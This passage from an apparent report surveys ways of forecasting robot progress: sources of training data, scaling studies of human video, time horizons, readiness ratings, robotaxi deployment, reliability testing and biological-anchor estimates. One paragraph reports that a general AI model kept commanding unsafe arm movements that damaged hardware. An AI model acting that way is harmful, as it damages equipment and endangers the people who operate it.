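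Against unfamiliar backgrounds, each tenfold increase in hours raised the robot's success rate by 4.7 percentage points more in the first series than in the second. Both series ended with the same 5,000 hours of video, so the first must have started with a lower success rate. If the two fitted lines meet at 5,000 hours, the success rate at 100 hours was about 8 points higher when the video covered 2,288 tasks than when it covered 62.

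*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared models pretrained on one collection of tabletop recordings with models pretrained on a similar amount of video from several sources. The models pretrained on the single collection made errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large when predicting a robot's wrist movements.

### Five sources of data

Teleoperation produces the most accurate records of what a robot did, but every hour recorded requires a robot and a trained operator. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even a cheap two-armed station costs about $20,000. For DROID, a well-known dataset, 50 people spent 12 months collecting 350 hours, or 7 hours each. Public robot data totals about 20,000 hours worldwide. Teleoperated robots also move slowly and often stand idle. In the paper's data, 100 hours of robot recordings contained about 8,000 movement sequences, while 100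 hours of egocentric video contained about 45,000.

Hand-held grippers let people collect data without a robot. A person does the task while holding a gripper like the robot's, usually with a camera attached. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, from the newsletter topicqueue, reports that Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of pretraining data came from this method. Even when the gripper matches the robot's, a person can make movements that the robot can't follow because its arm is different.

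Egocentric video is cheaper still. One open design for a head-mounted recorder costs under $200 in parts, according to topicqueue, and developers can also use video already on the internet. Goldberg objects that pictures of people don't reveal the exact motions, and that working out three-dimensional movement from flat images is very hard. Zheng and colleagues estimate the motions with software:

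1. It works out how the camera moved, so that a turn of the head doesn't look like a movement of the hand.
2. It estimates the positions of 21 points on each hand.
3. It converts the finger positions into joint angles that a particular robot hand can reach.
4. The model learns to predict the wrist movements and joint angles from the video, much as it would learn from a robot's recordings.

Motion estimates are noisy, but they seem to help. In an *Open-HumanWAM* test with 1,000 hours of video, models that predicted only future video succeeded 13% of the time against unfamiliar backgrounds. With motion estimates for half of the video, they succeeded 34.8% of the time. *Ego4WAM* (2026) found that 15,000 hours of video helped even without motion estimates. Cleaning the video also discards much of it. Ma and colleagues started with about 104,000 hours and kept 50,000 after removing footage with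 badly tracked hands or little activity.

Developers can simulate as many hours of robot data as their computing power allows. Goldberg says simulation works well for running and acrobatics but not for useful work with the hands. One likely reason is that simulators model physics inaccurately. A test called GAUGE, which topicqueue describes, compared three simulators with measurements of real objects. None was accurate on all 14 types of task, and the largest errors involved sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft objects that change shape.

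Goldberg prefers data from robots that are already doing paid work. He wants engineers to use conventional methods to make a robot good enough to sell, then improve it with the data it records on the job. His examples are Waymo and Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting robots, though a robot that sorts packages mostly collects data about packages. 1X, which makes humanoid robots, reports that its world model improved with more recordings of robots acting on their own.

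| Source | Scale so far | What limits it | Mismatch with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | About 20,000 public hours | A robot and an operator for every hour | Little, if it is the same robot |
| Hand-held grippers | 100,000 hours at Xiaomi | A person's time | The arm, and sometimes the cameras |
| Egocentric video | 1 million hours at Dyna Robotics | Finding, cleaning and labelling video | Human hands and estimated motions |
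| Simulation | No fixed limit | Computing power and building the scenes | Errors in contact, cloth and soft objects |
| Robots at work | About 6.7 million hours of driving at Waymo | Robots must already be useful | Little, but the jobs are narrow |

### Levine's case for real robot data

In his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argued that simulation, human video and hand-held grippers are poor substitutes for real robot data, much as a spork is a poor substitute for a spoon and a fork. He says a robot can learn from them only the behaviour that works both in the substitute and on the robot. Human video might show someone rolling a screw between their fingertips, for example, which a two-fingered gripper can't do.

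Developers can reduce the mismatch by restricting how people move or by hiding the human hand from the network, but both throw information away. Levine expects the problem to grow as networks improve, because a better network can more easily tell people from robots and learn different behaviour for each. He accepts these sources as a supplement to a large amount of real data. (His company has a stake in this, having recorded more than 10,000 hours on its own robots for an early model.)

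The best reply comes from comparisons that trained a model on equal hours of human video or robot recordings. In *HumanScale*, one version of a model trained on 5,000 hours of first-person human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings. Both then trained on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. On 25 other tasks, the error in predicting the robot's actions was 0.0204 after human video and 0.0254 after robot recordings. Increasing the robot recordings from 100 to 5,000 hours did not consistently improve results on those tasks.

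*Open-HumanWAM* repeated the comparison in simulation and measured success rates. Against unfamiliar backgrounds, 1,000 hours of human video led to 48.2% success, while 5,000 hours of robot data led to 45.6%. At 100 hours, robot data did slightly better.

These results show that human video can beat the robot data researchers have now. Most of the robot recordings came from a limited range of workspaces and tasks, so we can't tell whether human video would also beat equally varied robot data. The comparison also matched the two datasets by hours, which gave the version trained on human video many more movements to learn from.

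Yuan and colleagues provide some evidence on Levine's prediction about better networks by measuring how differently models represented pictures of people and of robots. As the amount of human video grew, the difference shrank in a vision-language-action model (VLA), the opposite of what Levine would expect. It didn't consistently shrink in a world-action model, which predicts future video as well as actions. But Levine's prediction was about more capable networks, and this experiment changed the amount of data.

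The same study also found a drawback of the kind Levine describes. With more human video, errors in predicting the position of a robot's wrist fell by 10% to 20%, but errors in predicting wrist rotation and finger position didn't consistently fall. Yuan and colleagues suspect this is because the hand estimates are too inaccurate for fine movements and because human and robot fingers touch things differently.

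Zheng and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 hours of human video, then on 50 hours of data from people and 4 hours from robots doing similar tabletop tasks. The model could then learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1. Models that skipped either the large video collection or the matched data failed. So far, human video seems to greatly reduce the need for robot data without removing it.

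### What the scaling studies measured

Zheng and colleagues trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. They fitted this formula to the error in predicting people's hand movements in videos kept out of training:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but that would make the squared error at 20,000 hours about −0.006, which is impossible. With D in thousands of hours, the formula gives 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. It fits the five points almost perfectly, but it can't hold forever because it predicts zero error at about 3 million hours. The Chinchilla formula for language models avoids this by including a minimum loss.

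The researchers also tested a real robot on five tasks, including sorting cards and moving liquid with a syringe. Its average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The robot had 100 demonstrations of each task, or 20 for rolling a shirt, so the tasks weren't new to it.

In *HumanScale*, error also fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the hours of human video. Going from 100 to 5,000 hours lowered error by 16% on the tasks used for fine-tuning and by 13% on new ones. The test on a real robot compared pretraining on human video with no robot-related pretraining, although the paper's summary might give the impression that human video also beat robot data there. On three tasks the robot had trained on, pretraining on human video raised success from 40% to 92.5% with familiar objects and from 0% to 90% with new ones.

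*Open-HumanWAM* extended the range to 50,000 hours and fitted a curve to success in simulation:

success = a + b × log₁₀(hours)

More human video mostly helped the robot do familiar tasks in new surroundings. All 50 tasks had robot demonstrations. Under the conditions shown in those demonstrations, the better of two designs succeeded 87% to 89% of the time, however much human video it had. Against new backgrounds, its success rate rose from 49.1% with 100 hours of video to 73.2% with 50,000. When clutter, lighting and table height changed too, the rate rose from 21.5% to 42.9% over the same range.

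Human video also reduced the number of robot demonstrations needed. Against new backgrounds, a model trained on 5,000 hours of human video and 5 robot demonstrations per task did better than one trained on 50 demonstrations and no human video.

EgoStudy kept its robot data fixed and increased human video from about 18 to 1,850 hours. After fine-tuning for a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the VLA's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8% and the world-action model's from 39.6% to 45.4%. Each figure comes from 240 trials, so chance alone could produce gains of this size, though both models improved.

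The widest range of data sizes comes from Dyna Robotics (2026), a company that announced in August that its DYNA-2 model had pretrained on over a million hours of human video and no robot data. According to topicqueue, the company tested models on 39 tasks before they had seen any robot data, and every score improved with more video. Ma and colleagues describe this as a scaling law for predicting robot actions, so these scores aren't success rates. With robot training on a separate set of 14 tasks, the overall score rose from 20% after 1,000 hours of human video to 28% after 10,000, 45% after 100,000 and 53% after a million.

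Topicqueue reports that the robot's success rate at turning a key in a lockbox jumped from zero with up to 100,000 hours of video to 90% with a million, although Dyna's press release says performance improved "smoothly and predictably". Topicqueue also says that the release's most striking figure, a rise from 20% to between 80% and 90%, comes from a single manufacturing task. Dyna designed and scored the tests itself and hasn't released the model. However, 27 of the 39 tasks come from a public dataset, so others could try to reproduce part of the result.

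The Chinese company JD makes a similar claim in *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), its own report on a robot model. JD trained the model on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of its human video, or about 5,300 to 53,000 hours. By topicqueue's account, scores on a real robot rose as video was added, with no sign of levelling off. JD also used more than 8,000 hours of robot demonstrations, so the result doesn't show what human video could do alone.

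| Study | Hours of human video | What it measured | Were the tasks new to the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoScale | 1,000 to 20,000 | Error on human video, completion score on a real robot | No |
| HumanScale | 100 to 5,000 | Error on robot recordings | Both new and familiar |
| Open-HumanWAM | 100 to 50,000 | Success in simulation | No, but the surroundings were |
| EgoStudy | 18 to 1,850 | Error on robot recordings, success in simulation | No |
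| DYNA-2, before robot training | 1,000 to 1 million | Predicting robot actions | Yes |
| DYNA-2, after robot training | 1,000 to 1 million | Scores on robot tasks | No |

Success on new tasks is the hardest test and the least studied. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) say in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* that even leading VLAs struggle with unfamiliar movements in new places. Ma and colleagues tested models on 20 tasks with a real robot, without further training. A model pretrained on 14,600 hours of robot data succeeded 20% of the time. Adding 45,900 hours of human video raised that to 30.5%.

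### Why lower error may not make a robot reliable

Suppose a robot has to push a plug into a socket and fails if it is more than 2 millimetres off. If its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres, it succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting the average squared error by a fifth raises that to only 74%. To succeed 99.9% of the time, the robot would need to cut the squared error to about one-eleventh of its original value. In EgoScale, 20 times as much video cut the error by about 37%.

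A steady fall in error can also produce a sudden jump in success. If a robot has to fit ten plugs in a row, halving the standard deviation of its error can raise its chance of fitting them all from 2% to 63%. Something like this might explain the lockbox key, although Dyna's results don't establish the cause.

A low average error can hide failure in the part of a task that matters most. In a 30-second demonstration with 900 readings, the final push into the socket might take up only nine. A model could greatly reduce its average error by predicting the other 891 better and still miss the socket. Error measured on recordings also leaves out compounding error.

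The scoring can even hide a collision. Zheng and colleagues averaged 16 predictions before comparing them with what the person did. Paths that pass a cup on the left and on the right average to a path through the cup, so a model that picks a side at random would score about the same as one that always hits the cup.

Completion scores have a different weakness, because they give partial credit. In EgoScale's test with tongs, a robot that picked up the tongs, lifted the fruit and then dropped it would get 0.6 out of 1. Even full success may not satisfy a customer. Dyna says DYNA-2 and its predecessor both completed a task 99.9% of the time, but the newer model's work passed the customer's quality standard 1.55 times as often. At a site where neither had trained, the pass rates were 87% for DYNA-2 and 46% for its predecessor.

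### How much data the curves call for

Extending the curves gives very different estimates of how much data robots need. A straight line through Dyna's four scores after robot training rises by 11.6 points per tenfold increase in video and reaches 90% at about 1.3 billion hours. That is close to Goldberg's 877 million, but probably by coincidence. Extending the better design's results in *Open-HumanWAM* gives about 4 million hours for 90% success against new backgrounds, and more than 40 billion when clutter, lighting and table height change as well.

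All of these figures assume that developers change only the amount of human video, but Ma and colleagues also made large gains by changing other parts of their method. Their model trained on 50,000 hours of human video succeeded 42.9% of the time in the hardest simulated conditions. For their finished model, they kept the same 50,000 hours and added wrist cameras, a short stage of training on human video filmed with similar cameras, and longer fine-tuning. Its success rate in essentially the same test was 68.9%. On the fitted trend, a gain that large would have taken nearly 2,000 times as much video. Another version, which also learned from robot data and from pictures of the desired result, reached 84.6%.

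## Forecasting robots from measured trends

To turn a figure such as 4 million hours of video into a date, a forecaster also has to estimate how fast the supply of video will grow. Projecting that growth is one of four common ways to forecast robots from measured trends, and none of them requires explaining why people learn from less data than machines.

| Method | Input | Extrapolation | Output | Where it can fail |
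|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of task a system can complete | The length keeps doubling at the same rate | A date for tasks of a given length | Long tasks aren't always the hard ones |
| Readiness | Evidence on named tasks | Tasks keep moving from laboratory to market | The likely order of automation | Gives no speed |
| Data to date | Hours of training data | Data keep growing and a scaling law holds | A date for a given success rate | Errors multiply along the chain |
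| Deployment and cost | Rides, miles and prices | Growth or decline continues | A date when robots are common or cheap | Rare failures, regulators or weak demand |

### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the measure for software work and set the rate at 50%. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended it to other fields with a formula equivalent to this:

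p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and β measures how strongly task length affects that chance. On METR's software tasks β averaged roughly 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by 1.8. By the same formula, a system with a one-hour horizon would succeed 99.9% of the time only on tasks that take a person about one second. The horizon is the amount of human labour a system can replace at a 50% success rate (METR, 2026), though readers often mistake it for how long the system can work alone.

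In software, mathematics and science questions, horizons ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. For driving, METR used reports of how far Teslas go on the company's self-driving software before the driver takes over. It converted miles to minutes, assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and multiplied by 0.69. (If a car fails at a constant rate, once every 100 minutes on average, it has a 50% chance of lasting 69 minutes.) Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months.

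A hundredfold gain requires 6.6 doublings. That would take about 11 years at driving's rate of 0.6 doublings a year, but only about 2.2 years at the rate of three a year that METR found for software in 2024. A driving forecast based on the software trend would therefore be almost nine years too early.

Tesla's own trend also has problems, because drivers may use the software only where they expect it to work well, and the mix of roads changes. The critical newsletter post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that city driving rose from 36% to 42% of the miles in Tesla's safety reports within a year. Such a shift could make a simple average look worse even if the software had improved on every type of road. METR avoided this by giving city and highway miles equal weight.

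METR left out Waymo, which it suspected was far ahead, because the company doesn't publish the necessary data. California's regulator now collects something close. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives rates for July to September 2026 of 4.9 stops for remote help per 1,000 miles and 6.0 collisions per million. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives Waymo's injury crashes as 0.67 per million miles across five cities. METR's method then produces three very different horizons:

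| What counts as a failure | Average miles between failures | 50% horizon, driving nonstop at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff help the car | 204 | 4.7 hours |
| Any collision, however minor | 167,000 | 160 days |
| A crash that injures someone | 1.5 million | 3.9 years |

The trend also depends on the definition. The rate of remote help did not change from the previous quarter, while collisions per mile fell by about 40%, so a forecaster could honestly report either no progress or very fast progress.

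### Looking for a horizon in robot hands

There seems to be no good time horizon yet for manipulation, or tasks in which a robot handles objects. METR had data from RLBench, a test for robot arms, but listed its task-by-task results as still to be collected. The nearest later measurement is a trend in scores from *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), in which nine general-purpose AI models controlled a real two-armed robot by specifying where each gripper should go. The six tasks included stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. Each model got 20 trials per task, with at most 40 actions per trial, and could earn partial credit.

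Between July and October 2026, the record score doubled every 53.9 days. The best score was 48.4%, so it can double only once more. If the trend continued, it would reach the maximum of 100% in about 56 days. A time horizon has no maximum, which is one reason forecasters like it.

The score is also a poor measure of whether a model finishes a job. All five of the stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of trials, but across all nine models only 6 of 180 trials ended with even one bottle standing up, and none with two. Leet and colleagues think allowing more actions would almost certainly help on the other tasks. *MotorMind* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It reports that a different system succeeded 66.7% of the time with a limit of 300 or 450 seconds, 50% with 900 seconds and 60% with an hour.

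These models also don't show the best that robots can do. According to Anthropic, a policy trained specifically for robot arms performs far better than a general model controlling the arm directly. But Leet and colleagues cite a simulated test in which one general model, GPT-6 Astra, beat all 40 published robot policies. The researchers who ran that test stopped their trials on real arms after 33 attempts because the model kept commanding unsafe movements that damaged the hardware.

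Even with better data, length may be a poor measure of difficulty for a robot. In *DexSuite* (2026), the best policies for one robot hand moved a pan 89% of the time but stacked objects only 9%. The step limits were 500 for the pan and 600 for stacking. With a β of 0.6, that extra length should have cut success from 89% to about 87%. This is only a rough check, because a step limit isn't the same as the time a person needs. The policies struggled to continue to a second object after handling the first, and the number of steps doesn't capture that.

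### Rating tasks one at a time

Another approach is to assess how close robots are to doing specific jobs. Rivière and Denain did this in February 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. They judged 14 tasks on reliability, speed compared with a person, cost and operating limits, and transfer to new objects and places, then gave each task one of five ratings.

| Level | What it requires | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
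| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Separate skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables in a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the laboratory | Most of the abilities, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
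| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Picking varied items in a warehouse, navigating underwater |

Amazon's Vulcan arm shows what the top rating requires. It handles items ranging from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person when it gets stuck. The warehouse makes this much easier, because Amazon can keep people out of the robot's area and store goods to suit it. At the other end of the scale, the best furniture-building robot could position one type of plank while a person drove all the screws, and the last plank needed special handles.

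Dyna's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels met the quality standard. Rivière and Denain still rated laundry as validated only in the laboratory, because household clothes vary more than towels do. They found that demonstrations differ from deployment in whether a skill has to transfer to new conditions, which most demonstrations don't test. Navigation is ahead partly because small errors matter less. A robot that is 10 centimetres off course can still cross a room, but it would fail to pick up a glass.

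Evidence from later in 2026 mostly supports this. *ManipScope* (2026), published in November, tested twelve robot policies on instruction-following and generalisation at three levels of difficulty. Every policy did worse as the level rose, and the best scores were 67%, 44% and 26%. A different policy led at each level, so results on the easiest tasks were a poor guide to which policy would do best on the hardest. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its 88% figure from Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. Physical Intelligence had a much higher success rate, 52%, on Holson's challenges, but it had trained on those specific tasks.

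Robots have made some progress in transferring what they learn to new sites and tasks. Dyna's newer model did much better than its older one at a site where neither had trained. Rivière and Denain's definition of cooking requires a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Skild AI's S1 can attempt a task after one video, but people still had to step in after failures, so it doesn't yet meet the definition.

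Readiness ratings give a plausible order of events but no dates. Holson expected the hardest of his household challenges to take a year to eighteen months, but robots completed most of the list in three months. He told Scientific American that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. A task can apparently reach the middle of Epoch's scale in months and then take fifteen years to reach the top.

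### From hours of data to a date

To estimate when robots will reach a given success rate, a forecaster can start with how much data developers have, assume a growth rate, and use a scaling curve to find when the data will be enough. The table starts from the million hours of human video that Dyna had in August 2026 and uses curves fitted to the results of Dyna and of *Open-HumanWAM*. The table's two growth rates are assumptions.

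| Target | Hours needed | Data grow tenfold a year | Data triple each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% success in simulation, new backgrounds | 4 million | 2027 | 2027 |
| 90% on Dyna's tests, straight line | 1.3 billion | 2029 | 2033 |
| 90% on Dyna's tests, S-shaped curve | 6.6 billion | 2030 | 2034 |
| 90% success in simulation, with clutter and changed lighting and table height | 40 billion | 2031 | 2036 |

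The first link is uncertain, because a million hours of one company's video may contain a lot of repetition. Growth may not last either, because paying people $20 an hour to record 40 billion hours would cost $800 billion. Companies could pay less by filming people at jobs they already do, but the video would then show whatever those jobs involve, whether or not a robot needs it.

The shape of the curve matters even more at high success rates. A straight line eventually passes 100%, which is impossible, so an S-shaped curve is more sensible. Both fit all four of Dyna's scores to within 4 percentage points. But reaching 99% would take 7.7 billion hours on the straight line and about 240 trillion on the S-shaped curve, or roughly five years of the waking life of everyone on Earth. A forecaster can't tell which curve is right from four measurements between 20% and 53%.

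Better methods would bring these dates forward. The changes that Ma and colleagues made to their finished model were equivalent to nearly 2,000 times as much video, which would save about seven years if data tripled every year. The assumption about methods can therefore matter as much as the assumption about data growth.

The last part of the forecast connects test results to how well robots work in people's homes. If Holson is right that each step towards generality takes ten times as much data, each step takes a year at the faster growth rate and about two years at the slower one, but nobody has counted the steps.

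### What robotaxis did next

Driverless taxis have the longest commercial record of any robot that works among the public, so they are a good test of forecasting deployment by extrapolation. Waymo provided 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* extended that growth and concluded that the company would more than likely reach a million a week by early 2026. In February 2026, Waymo reported more than 400,000, a little over 40% of that forecast, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports a later figure of more than 500,000.

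Waymo's driverless miles show the same slowdown. The total was 22.2 million by June 2024, according to The Verge Today, and 96 million a year later, according to EVMagz. Another year of the same 4.3-fold growth would have taken it to about 415 million. Waymo reports 271.3 million by June 2026. That is still fast growth, but a forecast from the first two figures would have been more than 50% too high.

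Some of the slowdown had little to do with average driving skill. In California, Waymo's rides fell by 3% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Hubbard links the weak summer to a pause in freeway driving, and notes that rides rebounded to a record in September. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone. California banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways six days later, and Waymo suspended paid freeway rides in every city that had them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said its recent construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, so the incidents that led to the suspension wouldn't have shown up in its crash rate.

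Waymo's safety record is otherwise strong. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo did worse than people in Austin. The company had driven only 14,000 driverless miles there by June 2024, so that result is probably based on little driving.

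Waymo drives well but hasn't yet made money. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier, it lost $1.43 billion on revenue of $343 million. These figures include other businesses in the division. But nearly half of the miles Waymo drove in California that quarter were without a passenger, and those miles need remote help too.

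### Extending a cost curve

Cost forecasts work the same way as deployment forecasts. A forecaster takes a series of past prices, assumes they will keep falling at a steady percentage rate, and calculates when a robot will cost less than the labour it replaces. Rivière and Denain estimate that a professional cleaning visit in the United States costs $175 on average. At that price, a $20,000 household robot would pay for itself after about 114 visits, or a little over two years of weekly cleaning, if it did the job as well and needed no repairs.

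Extrapolating from a short price series can give absurd results. In the experiment by Leet and colleagues, the lowest cost of completing one part of a task fell from $2.36 to $0.38 in 55 days, with a fitted halving time of 23.2 days. After another year at that rate, the cost would be less than a thousandth of a cent. The fit uses only three models, and the researchers call it exploratory. The cheapest model took over four minutes for each part it completed, while the fastest took about one minute and cost $4.51.

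Hardware prices are even less informative without the accompanying service fees. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) gives the price of Tesla's two-seat driverless car as $29,990, plus a compulsory subscription of $299 a month. Over five years, the subscription adds $17,940, or 60% of the purchase price.

### Why reliability takes so long to show

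If a robot succeeds 99.9% of the time and its trials are independent, it will complete n trials in a row with probability 0.999^n. To support a claim of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough failure-free trials that a robot no better than 99.9% would have got through them less than 5% of the time:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

Demonstrating 99.9% reliability therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,740 with one failure. For 99% reliability, 299 trials without a failure are enough, so each additional nine of reliability takes about ten times as many trials. At two minutes each, 3,000 trials would take 100 hours, not counting the time needed to put the socks back between trials.

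Research tests are much smaller. In *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026), ten trials per setting took about three hours of robot time in total. *Tri-Manual Visuomotor Imitation Learning of Robot Policies* (2026) used 25 trials per task for each of two training methods. One method succeeded in 129 of 150 trials and the other in 126. Even 25 successes in 25 trials would support a reliability of only 89%. It would have taken about 5,000 trials of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of two percentage points.

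The same arithmetic applies to driving. Compton's *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (2026) reports Tesla's announcement of that record in July 2026. If "notable" means an injury, 380,000 clean miles are compatible with up to 7.9 injury crashes per million miles, about twice the human rate of 3.77 in Waymo's cities. By October, Tesla claimed 3.11 million driverless miles without an injury, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with AI. That would lower the upper limit to about 0.96, which would be very good if the roads were comparable. But Tesla's driverless cars mostly keep to slow streets in small areas, and UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* says they don't use highways.

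The weak point in all these calculations is the assumption that trials are independent. Three thousand successes with one sock on one table are good evidence about that sock and table, but weaker evidence about others. Changing the software also changes the policy being tested, so strictly the count starts again. If a robot is improving fast, its developers may replace each policy before they have finished testing it.

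### Chosen videos and moving targets

A company can make an unreliable robot look finished by showing only its best video. If a robot succeeds 30% of the time, ten attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one good clip. Rivière and Denain noted Figure's one-hour uncut recording of package sorting because most demonstrations are short and heavily edited. Many also play at several times real speed.

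Benchmarks avoid some of this, but their rules affect the result. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports that policies sometimes complete a task and then undo it before the episode ends, so the score depends on when the tester stops. Leet and colleagues give credit for the furthest point reached, even if the robot later knocks everything over. They also had GPT-6 Astra grade the results, although it was one of the models being tested.

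People can game benchmarks as well. RoboArena asks volunteers to compare pairs of robot policies. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams signed up as assessors but often didn't finish their assigned evaluations. RoboArena uses tournament ratings, like those in chess. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends them because they need fewer expensive trials. These ratings show which policy is better but not how often either one succeeds, so they wouldn't change if every policy improved by the same amount.

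Measuring a trend requires much the same test from year to year, and few tests last that long. When METR (2026) added tasks and changed its testing system in January, its estimate of the software trend changed slightly. Holson has already replaced his household challenges with a harder set, so next year's success rate on the new list won't be comparable with the 52% on the old one.

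## Forecasting robots from brain comparisons and expert judgement

Many robot skills haven't been measured for long enough to extrapolate a trend, so forecasters often estimate when robots will have them by comparing machines with the human brain or asking experts.

### Waiting for a computer as fast as a brain

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match a brain. He started with the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because computer vision programs did some of the same work. He thought a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to replace the retina, and he multiplied that by 10,000 to get 10 trillion a second for the whole brain. From the trend in computing prices, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by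 2030.

Both arrived early. In 2003, Virginia Tech built a supercomputer of about that speed for $5.2 million, and by 2017 a $700 graphics card could do 11 trillion calculations a second. But no robot of 2017 could tidy an ordinary bedroom, so a computer of that speed wasn't enough.

Moravec's figure for the brain may also be too low. Erdil assumes 100 trillion synapses that each fire 1 to 100 times a second, and counts each firing as roughly one calculation. That gives 100 trillion to 10,000 trillion calculations a second, or 10 to 1,000 times Moravec's number. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, a factor of 1,000 makes the forecast date 25 years later.

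Erdil then multiplies by the billion seconds in about 30 years of life, which gives 10^23 to 10^25 calculations for everything a person learns by that age. Training some language models has already taken more. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and its training took about 3.6 × 10^25 calculations by the 6ND rule. Erdil concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks, since machines match it in computation and far exceed it in data. This conclusion depends on counting each synapse firing as one calculation, which may greatly underestimate the brain's computation.

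### Biological anchors as a calculation

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, turned this kind of comparison into a full forecast. *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* estimates how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It then asks when somebody could afford that much. Several of its estimates use a formula of this form:

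C = F × H × D

- C is the total computation for training
- F is how much the network calculates per second of experience, which Cotra put at about 10^16, or ten times her central estimate for the brain
- H is how many seconds of experience the network needs before it finds out whether it did well
- D is the number of such samples it needs, which she assumed would grow a little more slowly than the number of parameters

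With a round figure of 10^14 samples, C is 10^30 if the network gets useful feedback every second and 3.6 × 10^33 if it gets useful feedback only once an hour.

Assumptions about sample efficiency enter through D. C is proportional to D, so if the network needs ten times as many samples, training takes ten times as much computation, provided nothing else changes. H can have the same effect, because a task with rare feedback needs more experience per sample.

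Cotra also included two extreme cases. One assumes that a machine could learn as efficiently as a person does within a lifetime, which takes about 10^24 calculations. The other assumes that developers would have to repeat all the computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems, about 10^41 calculations. The two differ by a factor of 10^17, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how much of human learning happened before birth.

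How much the dates change depends on how fast affordable computation grows. The table starts from the lifetime figure of 10^24 and applies some of the ratios given earlier. The two growth rates it uses are assumptions.

| Experience the machine needs, compared with a person | Computation | Delay if computation grows fourfold a year | Delay if it doubles every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 10^24 | None | None |
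| 10 times | 10^25 | 1.7 years | 8 years |
| 70 times (Waymo, counting the driver's whole life) | 7 × 10^25 | 3.1 years | 15 years |
| 1,000 times | 10^27 | 5 years | 25 years |
| 150,000 times (Llama 3) | 1.5 × 10^29 | 8.6 years | 43 years |

A tenfold error in the data estimate therefore shifts the forecast by less than two years when spending on computation is rising fast, and by most of a decade when it isn't. The table probably makes these estimates look more precise than they are. Waymo's network is far smaller than a brain, for instance, and a developer might do more computation on each example to get by with fewer.

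The formula also leaves out the cost of getting data for robots, so computation might be affordable long before the recordings are. A billion seconds is about 278,000 hours. At $20 an hour, ten times that much data would cost about $56 million, and 150,000 times that much would cost over $800 billion.

Cotra forecast when a machine could do the work of a professional with a laptop. That work involves no lifting or grasping, so this was not a forecast about robots. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Her calculation helps show which assumptions matter, but it doesn't show whether they are correct.

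### Evolution's oldest skills

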